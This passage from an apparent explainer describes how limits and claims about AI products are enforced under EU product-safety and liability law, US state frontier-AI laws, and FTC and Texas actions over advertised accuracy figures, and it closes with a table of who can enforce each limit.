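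The omnibus now lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements for regulated products if another EU safety law gives at least equal protection. The Commission can limit Article 13 in this way, but not Article 26. A deployer of those products would therefore still have to follow the instructions, even if the Commission reduced what the Act requires the instructions to contain.

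By contrast, the omnibus moves machinery almost entirely out of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law. These include the requirements of Article 13 but not those of Article 26, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled machine will have no duty under the AI Act to follow the machine's instructions for use, though workplace safety law may require it.

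Systems already on the market when the duties start are also exempt. The omnibus clarifies that if a provider has lawfully supplied one unit by then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This rule suits products with stable designs, such as lifts, better than it suits language models. A provider that replaces the underlying model every few months will need to know whether each replacement counts as a significant change, and one that wants to stay exempt has a reason to keep using an old model.

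### Liability for injuries

The AI Act relies mainly on public authorities, but people who suffer harm can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

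The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and has to presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or the causal link once the claimant shows it is likely. This could matter a great deal for AI, because few patients could explain why a model gave a dangerous answer.

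A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider both the instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, so a stated limit gives the manufacturer only some protection. If a developer sells a health assistant with a datasheet that warns against using it for health decisions, a court may well give the warning little weight. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

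A contract also cannot limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A cap of 12 months' fees may bind the hospital that accepted it, but not the hospital's patient. A patient injured by a defective transistor in Europe could still sue onsemi, which would then have to recover the money from the equipment maker under its indemnity.

The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. For a hosted model, that responsibility may last as long as the developer can change the model.

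The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people don't use only for their work. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves. A driver wrongly rejected by the bus company's model would therefore have to rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination rules.

### US state laws for the largest developers

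California's SB 53 makes some large developers' own promises enforceable. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

The developer still chooses the limits in its framework, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A limit would be hard for the attorney general to enforce if outsiders can't tell which test result would cross it, as is the case with Anthropic's upper threshold for biology.

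SB 53 also requires developers to publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These items belong in a datasheet, but the law doesn't require customers to obey the restrictions, unlike Article 26 of the AI Act, which will do so for high-risk systems. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

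New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In California, an outsider may have only the developer's account of whether it followed its framework. An Illinois auditor will be able to check whether a developer kept to its limits, but the audit can't show whether those limits were sensible.

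### Two figures that regulators challenged

Older laws against deceptive trade apply to any number a developer publishes. A regulator doesn't have to show that the product injured anyone, only that the developer misled its customers or had no adequate evidence for its claim.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarized patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious made-up statements) of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. The two sides settled in September 2024 without a penalty. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated the rate accurately.

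The meaning of the figure depends on what counts as a severe error, who looked for errors and how many summaries they checked. Under the 3/*n* rule, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support its claim with 95 per cent confidence.

Under its settlement with Texas, Pieces must do one of two things for five years when it advertises a measurement of its product's accuracy. It must either explain what the measurement means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to support the claim. It must also tell customers about known risks and limitations. The settlement doesn't set a maximum error rate, so the company may sell a less accurate product as long as it describes the accuracy honestly.

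In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a detector for AI-written text. Workado advertised 98 per cent accuracy and said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. In independent testing, the detector was 53 per cent accurate on general text, which is close to chance if half of the samples came from AI.

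An accuracy of 98 per cent on academic writing might have been a good datasheet entry. But Workado sold the program to people checking blog posts and school essays, and because it omitted the test conditions, they had no way to know that the figure didn't apply to them. The FTC considered the claim a false promise.

The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado can't advertise the effectiveness of such a product unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it has to keep that evidence. Each violation of the order could cost the company up to $53,088.

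Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the figures were false. The cases still give developers a strong reason to publish test conditions. The specimen entry for the invented coding model, with its full test conditions, would be much safer to publish than the claim "98% accurate".

### Who can enforce each kind of limit

The EU entries for high-risk systems apply from the dates set by the omnibus.

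| Limit or promise | Who can enforce it | Against whom | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific figure that forms part of a sale | Buyer | Seller | The product misses the figure under the stated conditions |
| Derating rule in a purchase contract | Customer | Supplier | Drawings, calculations or logs; no failure needed |
| Usage policy for a hosted model | Developer | Customer | Request logs, if the developer can see them |
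| Licence for downloadable weights | Developer | Whoever accepted the licence | Evidence from outside the developer's own systems |
| Contents of instructions for a high-risk system in the EU | Public authorities | Provider | The instructions, technical documents and test results |
| Duty to follow those instructions | Public authorities | Deployer | The instructions and the deployer's logs |
| Safety that people are entitled to expect in the EU | Injured person | Manufacturer | Damage, defect and causal link, with help from presumptions |
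| Developer's published safety framework in California | State attorney general | Large frontier developer | The framework and evidence of a departure from it |
| Advertised accuracy or error rate in the US | FTC or state attorney general | Seller | The claim, and evidence that it was misleading or unsupported |
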